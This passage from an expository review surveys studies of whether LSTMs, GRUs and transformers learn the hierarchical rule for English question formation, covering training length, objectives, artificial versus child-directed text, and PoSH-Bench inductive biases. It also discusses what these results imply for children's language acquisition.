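Some details with no obvious connection to grammar also changed the results. A GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, while part of an LSTM's memory has no such limit and can act as a counter. Counting words makes it easier to find the first auxiliary. When McCoy and colleagues limited the LSTM's memory in the same way, its score on questions rose from 5% to 43%, and removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%. Scores for one type of network also ranged from 17% to 90% across random starts, so a researcher who tested only one network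 could have reached very different conclusions depending on its type and random start.

The 2020 experiments also bear on the idea that children learn from the rest of the language that rules depend on phrase structure, and then apply this to questions. McCoy and colleagues trained GRUs on a verb task and a question task at once. Only the hierarchical rule fit the verb examples, while the question examples also fit the rule of moving the first auxiliary. The networks still moved the first auxiliary in at least 90% of the test questions, so learning a hierarchical rule for verbs did not lead them to learn one for questions.

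McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning English as people do may require a bias that refers explicitly to phrase structure, at least when learning from text alone. They cautioned that children may be more inclined than networks to treat different parts of grammar alike, may hear some questions that show which rule is correct, and can use intonation and what they see. The successful network was also given the correct tree for every sentence, while a child has to work the trees out. Innate knowledge of grammar could help with that, but so could intonation or an understanding of what the speaker means. The tree network's success therefore leaves open how children learn the phrases that the question rule refers to.

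### Longer training and a different objective

Transformers at first looked no better than LSTMs at generalizing to new types of sentence. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) found that transformers did best of all the networks they tested on sentences like those in training, but strongly preferred linear rules on new types. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) got a very different result in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* by training for longer. Researchers usually stop when a network no longer improves on held-out sentences of the kind it is learning from, but Murty and colleagues carried on for 300,000 training steps. Long after performance on familiar types had levelled off, the transformers began to apply the hierarchical rule to unfamiliar ones. Average scores reached about 80% on tasks where earlier studies had reported less than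 20%.

Depth also mattered. Transformers with very few or very many layers seldom made the change, while most of those in between did. Earlier studies had used networks that were too shallow or too deep, and had stopped training them too soon.

Given this finding, some of the transformers that failed on child-sized text might have found the hierarchical rule with more training. Yedetore and colleagues, and later Lan and colleagues, stopped training when the error on held-out text had not improved for more than two epochs in a row. Murty and colleagues did not study how the amount of training data affects this late learning, so it is unclear whether it would happen on a small corpus. Chang and colleagues' unstable results after extra epochs on BabyLM text are not encouraging. A success that depended on so much repetition would also be weaker evidence about children.

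The training objective also mattered. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with five objectives on five tasks, including questions in English and German, passives and agreement. Only next-word prediction consistently led to strong hierarchical generalisation.

The training objectives differ in which errors the network learns from. Suppose a training example consists of the statement "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", a marker that asks for a question, and the question itself, for a total of 21 items including punctuation. A next-word model learns from its errors on all 21. Under the objective used in most earlier studies, a network learns only from its errors on the last ten, which make up the question. A network that never has to predict the statement is under less pressure to learn how statements are put together.

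Ahuja and colleagues used the method of Perfors and colleagues, which weighs a grammar's simplicity against its fit to the data, to explain why next-word prediction favours the hierarchical rule. For the agreement task, they wrote grammars that build phrases and grammars that work from left to right, and calculated which explained the training sentences better. Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically when the phrase-building grammar scored better, but did not in one case where the left-to-right grammar did. On this account, transformers have a general preference for simple explanations, and they learn the hierarchical rule when it is part of the simplest explanation of the data.

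Ahuja and colleagues also found both rules inside the same network. By switching off selected attention units in a trained transformer, they isolated one part that followed the hierarchical rule and another that followed the linear rule. Both parts existed throughout training, but the separation disappeared when the researchers added examples that fit only the hierarchical rule. A low score may therefore mean that the network has learned the right rule but gives more weight to the wrong one.

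Next-word prediction cannot be sufficient by itself. When Yedetore and colleagues trained networks this way on natural speech to children, the networks' behavior still fit the linear rule better than the hierarchical one. Children also have some idea of what a sentence means, which none of these objectives includes. According to Yang and colleagues, Yedetore and Kim (2024) improved transformers' learning of the hierarchical rule by adding information about meaning to their training. This supports the suggestion that richer input, and not only a stronger bias, could close part of the gap with children.

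### What artificial text leaves out

McCoy, Murty, Ahuja, Qin and their colleagues all used sentences generated by a small artificial grammar. Yang and colleagues note that most positive results on question formation come from such text. With it, researchers can exclude every question that would decide between the candidate rules, which they can't guarantee with transcripts, and can change one property at a time.

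But artificial text also makes the problem easier. Typical training sets contain 100,000 examples with a vocabulary of about 70 words, so each word appears in thousands of sentences. About half of the examples in the standard set are copying examples, and many of these have a clause inside the subject, the type that Qin and colleagues found decisive. The sentences have no false starts, unfinished phrases or rare words. When a transformer finds the hierarchical rule under these conditions, it shows that a bias for phrase structure need not be built in by hand, but the same transformer might not find the rule in ten million words of child-directed speech.

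### Giving child-sized models a bias

The third experiment with PoSH-Bench examined this question using realistic text. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers for ten epochs on a version of their 10-million-word child-oriented corpus without the direct evidence, and gave each model one of three biases. They chose these biases because earlier researchers had linked them to how children might learn.

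The weakest was practice on nested brackets. Before training on any English, the model spent 2,000 steps predicting sequences of brackets in which every opening bracket must be closed. This gave it practice in tracking which brackets are still open, as a speaker must track a subject whose verb has yet to come, but taught it nothing about English because the sequences contain no words.

The strongest bias used parse trees. A program marked how the words in each training sentence depend on one another. Training then encouraged the model to attend to words that are close in the tree, even if they are far apart in the sentence. In "The boy who has talked can read", this encourages the model to attend from *read* to *boy*, despite the clause between them.

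The last bias was a preference for recent words that faded during training. It imitates a child's growing memory and is a direct way of testing the "less is more" hypothesis. When the model decides how much attention to give a word, it first computes a score, and Yang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from that score:

penalty = 0.6ᵗ × d

Here *d* is the number of places back to the word and *t* is the epoch. Attention depends exponentially on the score, so a word ten places back keeps only about 0.25% of its normal weight, relative to the current word, at epoch 1, 46% at epoch 5 and 94% at epoch 10. The model can use little more than the last few words early in training, and nearly all the preceding words by the end.

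Yang and colleagues compared these models with an ordinary transformer on PoSH-Bench and on three broad grammar tests: BLiMP, Zorro and SCaMP, which includes both plausible and implausible sentences. Guidance from parse trees gave the best scores on all the broad tests, and the fading preference for recent words came next. On PoSH-Bench the differences were much smaller and less consistent, and no bias helped with every structure. Parse trees helped with binding and questions, and combining bracket practice with the fading preference helped with islands.

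Average scores on broad tests were therefore a poor guide to how well models learned the structures that matter most to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. A model may improve on BLiMP by making fewer mistakes with agreement and verb forms, which are common in any text, while learning little more about rare structures. Yang and colleagues suggest that learning rare structures may take several biases working together, and the result for islands is weak evidence for this. They also note that each bias can be implemented in several ways, and that they tried only one version of each with one group of settings.

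The gain from parse trees is modest given how much information they supply. The parser already encodes which words belong together in English, which no child knows at the start. McCoy and colleagues' tree network scored 99% on questions with similar help, but the correct tree controlled every step of its computation and the text was artificial. In PoSH-Bench, the trees only steered attention and the text was natural. Either difference could explain the smaller gain.

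Another approach makes a bias explicit before putting it into a network. A Bayesian learner like that of Perfors and colleagues has an explicit prior, unlike a network, but struggles with the large amounts of real text that networks handle well. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) train a network to take on a Bayesian model's prior before it learns a language. This would let researchers state the bias they are testing, which partly answers Lan and colleagues' complaint that nobody knows what a network's biases are. Yang and colleagues' models that did best on SCaMP, McCoy and Griffiths's test, did not reliably do better on rare structures.

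### What each kind of test can show about children

Changing the learner gives the clearest result when the new learner succeeds on unchanged, realistic text. The text must then be sufficient for a learner with that bias, though children may not share it. On artificial text, tree-shaped networks, longer training, a different objective and a different mix of statements have each led networks to the hierarchical rule. In 2023, transformers without built-in trees succeeded on the same tasks after longer training, although it had been reasonable to conclude from earlier experiments that a network needed them.

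Which bias helps a network learn matters as much as whether any bias does. Practice with brackets and a memory that grows over time could both stand for abilities that children use outside language. If either were enough for a network to learn the rare structures from a child's input, innate knowledge specific to language would be unnecessary for those structures. The case for such knowledge would be stronger if many general biases had been fairly tried and only guidance from parse trees worked. Yang and colleagues' results don't clearly support either conclusion, since parse trees helped more with questions and binding, while two general biases helped more with islands.

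Adding sentences to a network's training corpus can show that the network is able to learn a structure and that the original corpus lacked something it needed. A child who learns the structure from a corpus like the original must then differ from the network, either by learning better from the same sentences or by having information that the corpus leaves out, but enrichment alone does not show which. Enrichment is most informative when the added sentences are ones that some children hear.

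Qin and colleagues' result suggests a way to study this with children. Families differ in how often they use sentences with a clause inside the subject, such as "The boy who lives next door is coming". If children depend on these sentences as the transformers did, those who hear more of them should form complex questions correctly at a younger age. If children who hear almost none do just as well at the same age, that part of the input does not explain the difference between children and these networks.
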